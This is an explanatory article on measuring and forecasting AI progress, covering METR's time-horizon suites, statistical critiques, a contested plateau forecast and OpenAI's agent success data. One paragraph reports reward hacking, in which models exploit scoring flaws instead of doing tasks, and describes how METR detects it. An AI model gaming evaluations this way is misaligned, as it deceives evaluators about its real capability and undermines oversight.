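METR updated its task suite in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR dropped or rewrote tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could pass them without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to a different software framework and retested 14 of the 33 models it had tested before.

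On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old one. Since 2024 it was 89 days, compared with 109. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if METR had retested the oldest models instead of reusing their old scores.

The two versions tested the same models on different sets of tasks. On the old suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes and the first GPT-4 had one of 5.4 minutes, a ratio of 26. On the new suite, their horizons were 214 and 3.5 minutes, a ratio of 61. Over the 29 months between the two models, the horizon therefore doubled 4.7 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one. METR concedes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

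A third version followed in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the updated suite includes much longer tasks, along with a few that require judgment and that METR's staff grade by hand. The horizons of the leading models double every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

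| Published | Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | 228 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| January 2026 | 228 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 | suite with much longer tasks | recent | 3.6 months | 10× |

These doubling times don't shorten steadily, since the November figure of about 110 days lies between the two January figures. Depending on the period chosen, estimated growth ranges from sevenfold to seventeenfold a year, or from a factor of 48 to about 300 over two years. All the recent doubling times are well below seven months, however, so growth since 2023 has been faster than the original trend.

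### Too few long tasks

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explained that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken its contractors eight hours or less. The leading models could now do most of those.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at the 131-day rate. The estimate shows that Opus 4.6 was very good at these tasks, but gives little indication of whether it was on the trend or far above it. Cotra works at METR, and by March her own January forecast for the end of 2026 already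 looked too low. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR added no more models to that version of the chart.

When a model has only a few failures, statistical details begin to matter. In a March research note, METR (2026) described an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress, which is small compared with the confidence intervals.

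The 80% horizons are even less reliable. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that they are not fully independent of the 50% horizons, since both come from a single curve with two constants. Suppose the imaginary model learns to solve a few very long tasks that it used to fail. The best-fitting curve shifts toward longer tasks and becomes flatter, say with a 50% horizon of 160 minutes and β = 0.5. The model's 80% horizon then falls from 26 minutes to 23, although it has got better at long tasks and no worse at short ones. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with a different statistical model, argues that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

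Cheating can matter even more than any of this. Some models exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keywords to search for suspicious attempts, has several people check them, and then decides how to score them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, the horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. The lower estimate is too low if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly, while the higher one includes credit for work the model never did. The two are more than four and a half doublings apart. The higher estimate is also far beyond the longest tasks in the January suite, which take a person about 30 hours, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

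### Errors in the human times

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. A time horizon is expressed as the time people take to complete a task, so errors in these estimates directly affect the result.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November, tests how such errors affect METR's results. It treats the human times as uncertain, where METR treats them as exact, and recalculates the results after varying those times in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed a lot. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals usually differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor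 of 2.3.

The doubling time holds up for a simple reason. If every human time is too long by the same factor c, every horizon H is too long by c as well, and

log₂(cH) = log₂ H + log₂ c

Multiplying every horizon by a constant c moves the whole line on the chart up by log₂ c and leaves its slope unchanged. As with the thousandfold pond, a constant factor shifts every date by the same amount. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, AI would have reached every horizon on the chart about five months earlier or later than it seems to have.

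METR's time horizons could be too low or too high. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, who would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. When ErnestScribbler took them into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. On the other hand, METR thinks its timings probably overstate how long an expert needs, because its contractors start each task with no background, which it compares to being a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would be faster, and the AI's horizon would be shorter if measured against that person's time.

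Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to its strongest people, and asks METR for the data to test this. If so, a typical professional would need longer for the long tasks than METR estimates. The published horizons of the newest models would then be too low compared with those of older models, and the true doubling time would be even shorter than the published one.

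### An easy stretch from 3 to 30 minutes

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption. They used the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time.

Task difficulty for AI mostly rises steadily with task length, but it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A 15-minute task in this suite is barely harder for an AI than a four-minute one, so a model that can just manage the four-minute tasks needs only a little improvement to manage the 15-minute ones, which nearly quadruples its horizon. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

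The evidence for this is good. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to some families of tasks and used them to predict results on the others. Their predictions were better than those of METR's approach on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

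This complicates the 131-day doubling time, which is measured from GPT-4 in 2023, at about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model when METR published its January suite, reached 320 minutes, 6.5 doublings later. The first three of those doublings lie in the easy stretch.

But the easy stretch can't explain the recent fast growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes on the January suite. Going from there to a working week in November 2026 is a little over five doublings in 21 months, or one every four months. This comparison is rough because it uses two task suites, but it suggests that growth stayed fast after the easy stretch.

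Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that nobody knows in advance how difficulty rises among tasks longer than those in the January suite. Horizons could shoot up with little improvement in the models if difficulty again barely rises with task length, or stall if it rises steeply.

### What doubles when a time horizon doubles

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each AI an ability score, which depends on how many tasks it completes and how hard those tasks are. The score has no natural unit, so they rescaled the scores to lay them over METR's chart, which they matched almost exactly. METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a straight line on it means that ability has risen by about the same amount each year.

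The formula for the horizon, t = 2^(α/β), shows how this can also be exponential growth, because adding a fixed amount to α multiplies t by a fixed factor. For the imaginary model, with β = 0.6, the horizon doubles whenever α rises by 0.6. The table covers six doublings and adds a third measure of the same progress, the model's success rate on tasks that take a person two hours.

| Ability (α) | Time horizon | Success on two-hour tasks |
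| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 | 15 minutes | 14% |
| 2.9 | 30 minutes | 23% |
| 3.5 | 1 hour | 35% |
| 4.1 | 2 hours | 50% |
| 4.7 | 4 hours | 65% |
| 5.3 | 8 hours | 77% |
| 5.9 | 16 hours | 86% |

If each row is one period later than the last, ability grows in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially and the success rate follows an S-curve. Although the model's ability improves at the same rate throughout, the last column alone makes progress look as if it is slowing down, while the middle column shows growth like that in the lily pond.

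The Epoch Capabilities Index is a real measure of the first kind. Like Nguyen and Fithian's scores, it comes from item-response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. It uses the pattern of scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. Because it doesn't require data on how long anything takes a person, it can combine many benchmarks in one number, but a point on the index has no meaning outside it.

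Since late 2024, the best score on the index has risen 14 points a year, while horizons have grown roughly seven- to tenfold a year, or about three doublings. One doubling therefore corresponds to four or five points. Forecasters use this link to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than one such estimate, which gives 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, 2026.

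The index rises only approximately in a straight line. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have gained points on a similar index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If a doubling of task length still corresponded to the same number of points, Anthropic's doubling time would have fallen by almost half.

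Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can be said to show the true rate of AI progress. If so, we can't say that the index shows the true rate and hours exaggerate it. Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis holds that no scale of AI capability is like this. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

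This seems right about capability in general, but some units are better than others for narrower questions. The success rate is more useful to a customer who needs a two-hour job done a thousand times, while the horizon is more useful to one who wants to know the largest project an AI can take on. A doubling has a definite meaning in each case, but the two customers will rightly disagree about whether the AI has become twice as useful.

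### Five thousand times more capable

Many published claims skip this step. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says that, according to METR, AI gets twice as good roughly every seven months. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete. In the table above, one doubling of the horizon raises the success rate on two-hour tasks from 50% to 65%, which few people would call twice as good.

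O'Neill and colleagues make the same jump over a longer period when they project that AI will be 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. Their arithmetic is correct, since about twelve doublings at seven months each run from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the spring of 2030.

On the January suite, GPT-4's 50% horizon is three and a half minutes, so a horizon 5,000 times as long would be about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. O'Neill and colleagues use the stricter 80% standard. If 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, as for the imaginary model, they are predicting an AI that usually completes a job of a week and a half. That would be an enormous change for anyone who employs programmers. But "5,000 times more capable" suggests an AI beyond human comparison, even though an ordinary engineer can handle a job of that length.

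The factor of 5,000 applies only to task length in hours. The same twelve doublings correspond to 50 to 60 points on Epoch's index. If β is again 0.6, the success rate on two-hour tasks would rise from about 4% to 99%, a 22-fold increase.

The claim overstates what a 5,000-fold increase would mean, and it has so far underestimated how fast horizons would grow. At seven months per doubling, the best models of November 2026 would have 50% horizons of about four and a half hours, but they have reached a working week. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, 50% horizons will reach 5,000 times GPT-4's in the autumn of 2027, two and a half years earlier than the claim predicts.

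### METR's case for human time

METR chose hours as its unit because people understand them. A score of 80% on a benchmark means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions, and 150 points on an index mean even less, whereas almost everyone has an idea of what a programmer can do in a day. Hours also have a rough economic meaning, since an employer pays about twice as much for a job that takes twice as long.

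METR interprets its time horizons more cautiously than many who quote them. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do everyone's job, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that a program can't score. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves vary widely, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. In some fields, a horizon in hours is of little use even if it doubles quickly, because human time is a poor guide to whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found this, METR's own work on video understanding and a later study of a wide range of economically relevant tasks.

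METR can also point out that the trend has held through two changes of tasks and an outside reanalysis. That is an achievement for a forecast that many people expected to fail. But the confirmation is less independent than it may appear, because 155 of the 228 tasks in the January suite came from the old one. Growth has remained exponential but has been faster than the original doubling time of seven months implied, so anyone who relied on that figure after 2023 underestimated progress.

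Exponential growth also fitted the data up to March 2025 better than the other simple curves METR tried, and much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a fixed date. METR rejects a logistic curve for the trend because it sees no sign of a slowdown and because, as with the lily early in its growth, the level of any ceiling can't be estimated from the data.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to the January data and finds that they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

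## A 2026 forecast that AI progress would level off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 leading models in the data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, which would mean that AI progress had already been slowing for eight months when the paper came out.

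METR's original study had also tried a logistic curve and placed the inflection point far in the future, but less than a year later, a fit of the same type of curve placed it in the past.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fit also implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a running forum post, lists METR's time horizons for the models on either side of the June inflection point as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and 110 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025). The curve must therefore pass through about 100 minutes in June and level off near 200 minutes.

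### Base models multiplied by reasoning

A fitted curve doesn't explain why growth should stop, so Ge and colleagues also built a model with a mechanism. They split an AI's ability into what the base language model can do and what it gains from reasoning, meaning training to work through a problem step by step before answering. Each part follows its own logistic curve, and the two multiply:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

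Here h is the time horizon of a model released on date d. The curves b (base ability) and r (reasoning) each rise from 0 to 1, and the reasoning term applies only to models with reasoning training. The constant γ₁ sets the scale, and γ₂ sets how much reasoning can add. With γ₂ = 9, for example, a model with r = 1 would have a horizon ten times as long as it would without the reasoning term.

In the fitted model, base ability reaches its inflection point on November 21, 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning reaches its inflection point on June 6, 2026. Ge and colleagues argue that making base models bigger became too expensive, and that reasoning arrived just in time to keep the total rising. The model follows METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

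Multiplying the two parts is sensible, since reasoning is of little use without knowledge. Epoch AI's capability index also shows that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. But the mathematics supports the idea less than it seems to.

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of k technologies, each following its own logistic curve, with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Once j technologies have levelled off, it grows roughly like e^((k−j)x), because only k − j are still growing. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. The doubling time is 1.5 times its original length after one technology has levelled off, and three times its original length after two have.

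Ge and colleagues describe this growth as exponential until the final inflection point, although they note that its rate decays. On a logarithmic scale, the curve bends downward from the first inflection point. METR's data bend upward because the doubling time has shortened since 2023. The fitted model can match this only because it adds reasoning partway through. A stack of S-curves can look like a straight line on METR's chart only if new technologies keep arriving.

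### Squared minutes

Ge and colleagues scored each curve by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the curve and METR's measurements. The square root of this error gives the size of a typical gap in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss | What the fit minimized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes | error in minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes | error in predicting task results |
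| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | error in the logarithm |
| Base × reasoning, both splines (flexible curves) | 512 | 23 minutes | error in predicting task results |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes | error in predicting task results |

The single logistic curve has by far the best score, but it is also the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to minimize this particular score. The bottom row shows how much that matters. When γ₂ is close to zero, the model with two exponentials becomes a single exponential, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's curve. Its error is eight times as large because the fitting procedure minimized something else, so its bad score is not evidence against exponential growth.

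All these errors are also in-sample, meaning they measure how well each curve matches the data used to fit it. Adding constants to a curve nearly always reduces this kind of error. METR's exponential has two constants, the single logistic curve has three, and the base-times-reasoning model has six, all fitted to data from 15 AI models.

The choice of minutes matters even more, because squared errors in minutes come almost entirely from the newest models. Missing GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 162 minutes by 10% adds about 17 to the mean squared error. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection point on June 6, 2025 can pass exactly through those 162 minutes and still give GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of about 10 seconds. METR measured 5.4 minutes, so the curve is wrong by a factor of 33, but this adds less than 2 to the mean squared error. The same curve gives GPT-2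 about 20 millionths of a second, where METR measured two seconds, and this adds practically nothing.

So a curve can score very well while being absurdly wrong about everything before 2024. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so that an error by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Epoch AI also takes logarithms of METR's horizons in its work on whether progress has accelerated. Recent models arguably deserve more weight, since a slowdown would show up in them first, but METR's measurements aren't precise enough for the comparison in the table. METR estimates that its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which for GPT-5.1 Codex Max means a range from 80 minutes to more than five hours. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise, but still not precise enough to favor a curve that misses by 5 minutes over one that misses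 by 18.

Ge and colleagues list most of these problems themselves. They say that the comparison between curves isn't fair and that they had too few models to hold any back for a test.

### Twelve hours against a ceiling of three

The first of METR's new results to test the curve predates the paper, which is dated February 9, 2026. On December 19, 2025, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old task suite. This is well above the implied ceiling of 200 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours, so Opus 4.5 alone couldn't show whether the ceiling was wrong.

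Claude Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence against the forecast. METR added it eleven days after the date on the paper, with a horizon of about 12 hours, while the logistic curve had a ceiling of about three. Part of the gap comes from METR's change of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to a little over five hours, still just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 hours. Cotra also gives a cruder count that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four reliably.

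METR's original trend was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes gives 2.8 hours for February 2026, still almost the same as the logistic curve, and Opus 4.6 was far above both. Growth had sped up. An exponential can fit that with a shorter doubling time, but a curve with a ceiling near three hours can't.

The base-times-reasoning model took longer to fail. It puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, when r is at half its final value and b is already past half of its own, so the horizon can grow less than fourfold after that. Until then the model follows METR's seven-month trend, which gives a horizon of four to five hours for that month, so its ceiling must be below 20 hours. Faisal reports that by November the leading AI models could complete tasks of about a working week. METR measured this on a newer set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but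 the horizon was at least twice the ceiling and still doubling every 3.6 months.

A defender could reply that another breakthrough has started a third curve, which the model allows. But if any continued growth counts as proof of a new breakthrough, the model is compatible with every outcome and can't predict when progress will stop.

### A competing hypothesis with a firmer title

Ge and colleagues presented all of this tentatively. They subtitled the paper "A Competing Hypothesis", called continued exponential growth plausible, and wrote that data alone can't rule out either possibility. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, because governments were basing policy on them and students were using them to choose careers. They also asked others to use new data to check which models had forecast better.

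The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted a later version as a position paper titled "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". The original title had posed this as a question. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past and disclaims a rigorous forecast, and it now also calls for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts. It does not mention the models that METR measured after November 2025.

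The modest version of the argument holds up well. METR's seven-month doubling time was fragile, although it failed because growth was faster than it implied. The evidence never supported a claim as strong as the new title, and by the time of the conference it favored the opposite conclusion.

### Two ceilings ten times apart

The trouble with the forecast goes deeper than the choice of minutes, because early data reveal as little about AI's ceiling as about the lily's. Suppose an AI's time horizon starts at one minute and would double once per period if nothing held it back. With a ceiling of M minutes, the logistic curve after n periods is approximately

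h = M × 2ⁿ / (M + 2ⁿ)

The table compares a ceiling of 1,000 minutes, about two working days, with a ceiling of 10,000 minutes, about a working month.

| Periods | Ceiling of 1,000 minutes | Ceiling of 10,000 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 16 | 985 | 8,676 |

After six periods the curves are 6% apart. If a measurement can be off by a factor of two, as METR's can, a single measurement couldn't be used to distinguish them even after ten periods, when the lower curve has just passed its inflection point. Fitting a curve to measurements of many models averages out some of the error and could make the difference detectable a little earlier, but with only six periods of data, anyone choosing between the curves is guessing.

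As with the larger pond, the higher ceiling only delays the inflection point. The delay is 3.3 doubling periods, which is almost two years if each doubling takes seven months and one year if it takes 3.6 months.

A blog post, *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, tested this. It generated 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added a little noise and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software failed to find an answer when the points came only from the early part of the curve, and generating more points from that part didn't help. It also failed with points up to the inflection point. With points up to 88% of the ceiling, its estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 over a thousand repetitions. The range shrank to between 0.90 and 1.18 only when the points reached 95% of the ceiling.

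The experiment assumes that the curve is logistic, but nobody knows whether this is true of AI progress. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that estimating the ceiling is even harder without this assumption. It constructs a family of S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Before that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many perfect early measurements couldn't distinguish them. Real processes can behave like this. For example, if the first people to buy a new gadget are quite unlike the majority who might buy it later, early sales contain no information about the size of the market.

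Fits to early data also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues find that the fitted inflection point is usually close to the date of the forecast, and that the fitted ceiling tends toward twice the current level. They advise treating such a ceiling as a lower bound in most cases. Ge and colleagues' single curve follows this pattern, with an inflection point less than six months before their last data point and a ceiling only about a quarter above the longest horizon in their data.

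Sandberg and colleagues' main remedy is to use knowledge from outside the curve. In one of their simulations, five noisy points from before the inflection point gave an average estimate of 0.88 for a true ceiling of 1. When the growth rate was known in advance, the average was 1.04. Both figures are averages over 500 trials, and any single estimate was much less certain.

### The peak of an epidemic

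Epidemics are a good test of this remedy, because the mechanism is well understood and the ceiling can't exceed the population. In the spring of 2020, many researchers tried to predict when COVID-19 infections would peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone could forecast a peak precisely before it happened, and answered in their abstract that no one could.

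They used a standard epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead, and added a group of people confined at home. They fitted it to Spain's daily figures from March 1 to March 29, two weeks into the national lockdown. The model matched the past data well, but its forecasts, all compatible with that data, ranged from active cases levelling off to continued exponential growth. The lockdown brought infections to a peak in only 26% of the forecasts.

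The peak came around April 18, after Spain closed all non-essential businesses on March 30. Castro and colleagues think the closure may have helped a great deal. The 26% forecast was made under the earlier rules and stopped applying when they changed, so the timing of the peak doesn't make it wrong. AI forecasts can also stop applying, because companies can respond to a slowdown by changing what they spend money on.

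Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues used their own model to generate perfect data for an epidemic that the lockdown would fail to stop, then fitted the model to the data from the growing phase. The fitted model gave the lockdown only a 3% chance of succeeding, but its forecasts of the timing and the numbers still varied widely.

Their most useful result for AI concerns curves that have begun to bend. Spain's case numbers were bending downward on a logarithmic scale by late March. In the model, this happens both when an epidemic is about to peak and when it is only passing from fast to slower exponential growth. So a bend in METR's chart would not prove that AI was approaching a ceiling. If spending on AI stopped rising, for example, training compute would keep doubling, but more slowly.

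An outbreak can also level off and start again. SARS spread through Toronto in two waves in 2003. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a separate S-curve to each wave and found that the three turning points could first have been detected from the data ten, five and seven days after they happened. For much of April, someone who fitted a single S-curve would have concluded that the outbreak was nearly over.

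### Solar panels, birth rates and aircraft

Scott Alexander responded to Ge and colleagues in May 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, where he ranked their paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Second place went to solar power forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report, which repeatedly and wrongly predicted that growth in new installations would level off. Third place went to United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates about to flatten in countries where they went on falling.

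Birth rates can't go below zero, and Alexander thinks South Korea's may have stopped falling last year. The forecasters were right to expect the decline to level off, but they kept expecting it to happen immediately. Sandberg and colleagues describe the same bias in fitted inflection points.

But Alexander chose his examples because the forecasters had failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. The record of oil forecasts is more mixed. Sandberg and colleagues recount that in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970 and stayed below that level for decades, until shale drilling raised it higher. World production has kept rising past one predicted peak after another. Extrapolation can fail just as quickly. The 3.4-month doubling time for training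 compute stopped holding almost as soon as OpenAI published it.

Alexander's example of the airspeed record is closer to the dispute over AI. The record rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. Each improved quickly, approached its physical limits and was replaced by the next. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to propeller aircraft might have estimated their top speed correctly but badly underestimated how fast people would eventually fly. The record has not risen since ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster.

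Ge and colleagues' model has the same structure, with base models in place of propellers and reasoning in place of turbojets. Despite his mockery, Alexander agrees with them that progress consists of successive S-curves and will slow if no new one arrives. They disagree about what to assume when nobody knows whether one is coming.

### Lindy's law and the 22% chance

Alexander prefers to forecast a trend by studying what drives it. He gives epidemics as an example, which is a poor choice given Castro and colleagues' results. For cases of true ignorance, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that one should expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

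The rule has a simple derivation. Suppose an observer comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend is A years old, it will end within the next x years only if that share is greater than A/(A + x). The chance of this is

P = x / (A + x)

Alexander illustrates the idea with two geysers. For a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance (60/70) of an eruption within the next hour. For one that last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

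Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. Under the formula, it had a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance of ending within two years and a 7/(7 + 7), or 50%, chance of ending within seven. Alexander calls seven more years the average, but it is the median. The average under this formula is infinite, because a small share of trends last extremely long.

The 22% depends heavily on the start date. These are the results for May 2026, when Alexander was writing.

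| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance that it ends within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 13% |
| Alexander's earlier date, 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| Alexander's main date, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.2 | 39% |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 1.7 | 55% |

Alexander admits that his date is somewhat arbitrary, but he also says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which implies a later date. METR's doubling time became much shorter in 2023 or 2024, so the current trend was two or three years old, and its chance of ending within two years was 40% to 50%. It could also end by speeding up again. The rule therefore gives less reason to expect the fast recent trend to continue than the long, slow one, and the most dramatic forecasts depend on the recent trend.

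Sandberg and colleagues discuss a close relative of Lindy's law, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's "Copernican principle". They reject it for estimating how high an S-curve will go, because an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so an observer is least likely to be halfway up. They cautiously accept it for estimating when the inflection point will come if the starting time is known, but people disagree about the starting time for AI.

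The rule also leaves out anything an observer knows about limits. On day 29 of the lily-pad riddle, it gives a 3% chance (1/30) that the lily's growth will end within a day, but the owner knows it will because he can see that half the pond is already full. Alexander would agree that the owner shouldn't use Lindy's law, since he offers it only to people who treat a trend as a black box. But AI isn't a black box in this sense, because its growth depends on spending, chips and electricity, and forecasters can estimate how long each can keep growing at the present rate. Alexander asks anyone who predicts a ceiling to make such estimates and to explain where existing models are wrong. Ge and colleagues attribute the levelling off of base models to the cost of scaling, but don't calculate what companies could afford.

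## Benchmark time horizons and AI's record on real research work

METR's time horizons exceeded both the predicted plateau and METR's own seven-month trend. But they measure how well AI does on METR's tasks, most of which are self-contained and scored automatically, and few employers have much work like that. Predicting when AI will transform research therefore requires knowing how closely benchmark horizons track what AI gets done at work.

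Forecasters had almost no data on this until autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Google published figures on how their staff use AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

In OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at what a researcher asked for. OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and groups the rest by how long they would probably have taken a person. METR times people on part of its task suite, but OpenAI does not time people on these tasks, so its task lengths are estimates, as are the classifier's judgments of success.

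A follow-up with the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of November 18, uses an updated version of this method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

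In this table, an agent succeeds at a task only if it needed no corrections. That is a strict standard, because the September report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Agents therefore contribute to many more tasks than the table shows.

Agents' success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing the inference and serving code that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, reports the 25% as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because agents presumably completed some of the remaining tasks with help.

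These rates translate into very different savings. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes a tenth of the time the task would take a person, and that the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch. With a success rate p, delegating then costs the researcher

0.1 + (1 − p)

of the original time. At 79% the researcher saves about two thirds of the work. At 46% the saving is about a third, and at 25% it is only 15%, which a few subtle errors could easily wipe out.

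OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. This could bias the trend in either direction. If researchers have learned which tasks agents are good at, the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. But researchers also give better agents harder work, and the September report found that they were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If they always delegated up to the point where about half the attempts failed, the success rate would stay near 50% even as the agents improved. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because one four-hour task can be much harder than another.

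Usage of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. At that pace, spending doubles every six weeks, while success on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double. Some of the extra spending may reflect a switch to more expensive models. The growth in spending resembles the lily pond analogy, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its output.

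### Google's 88 percent

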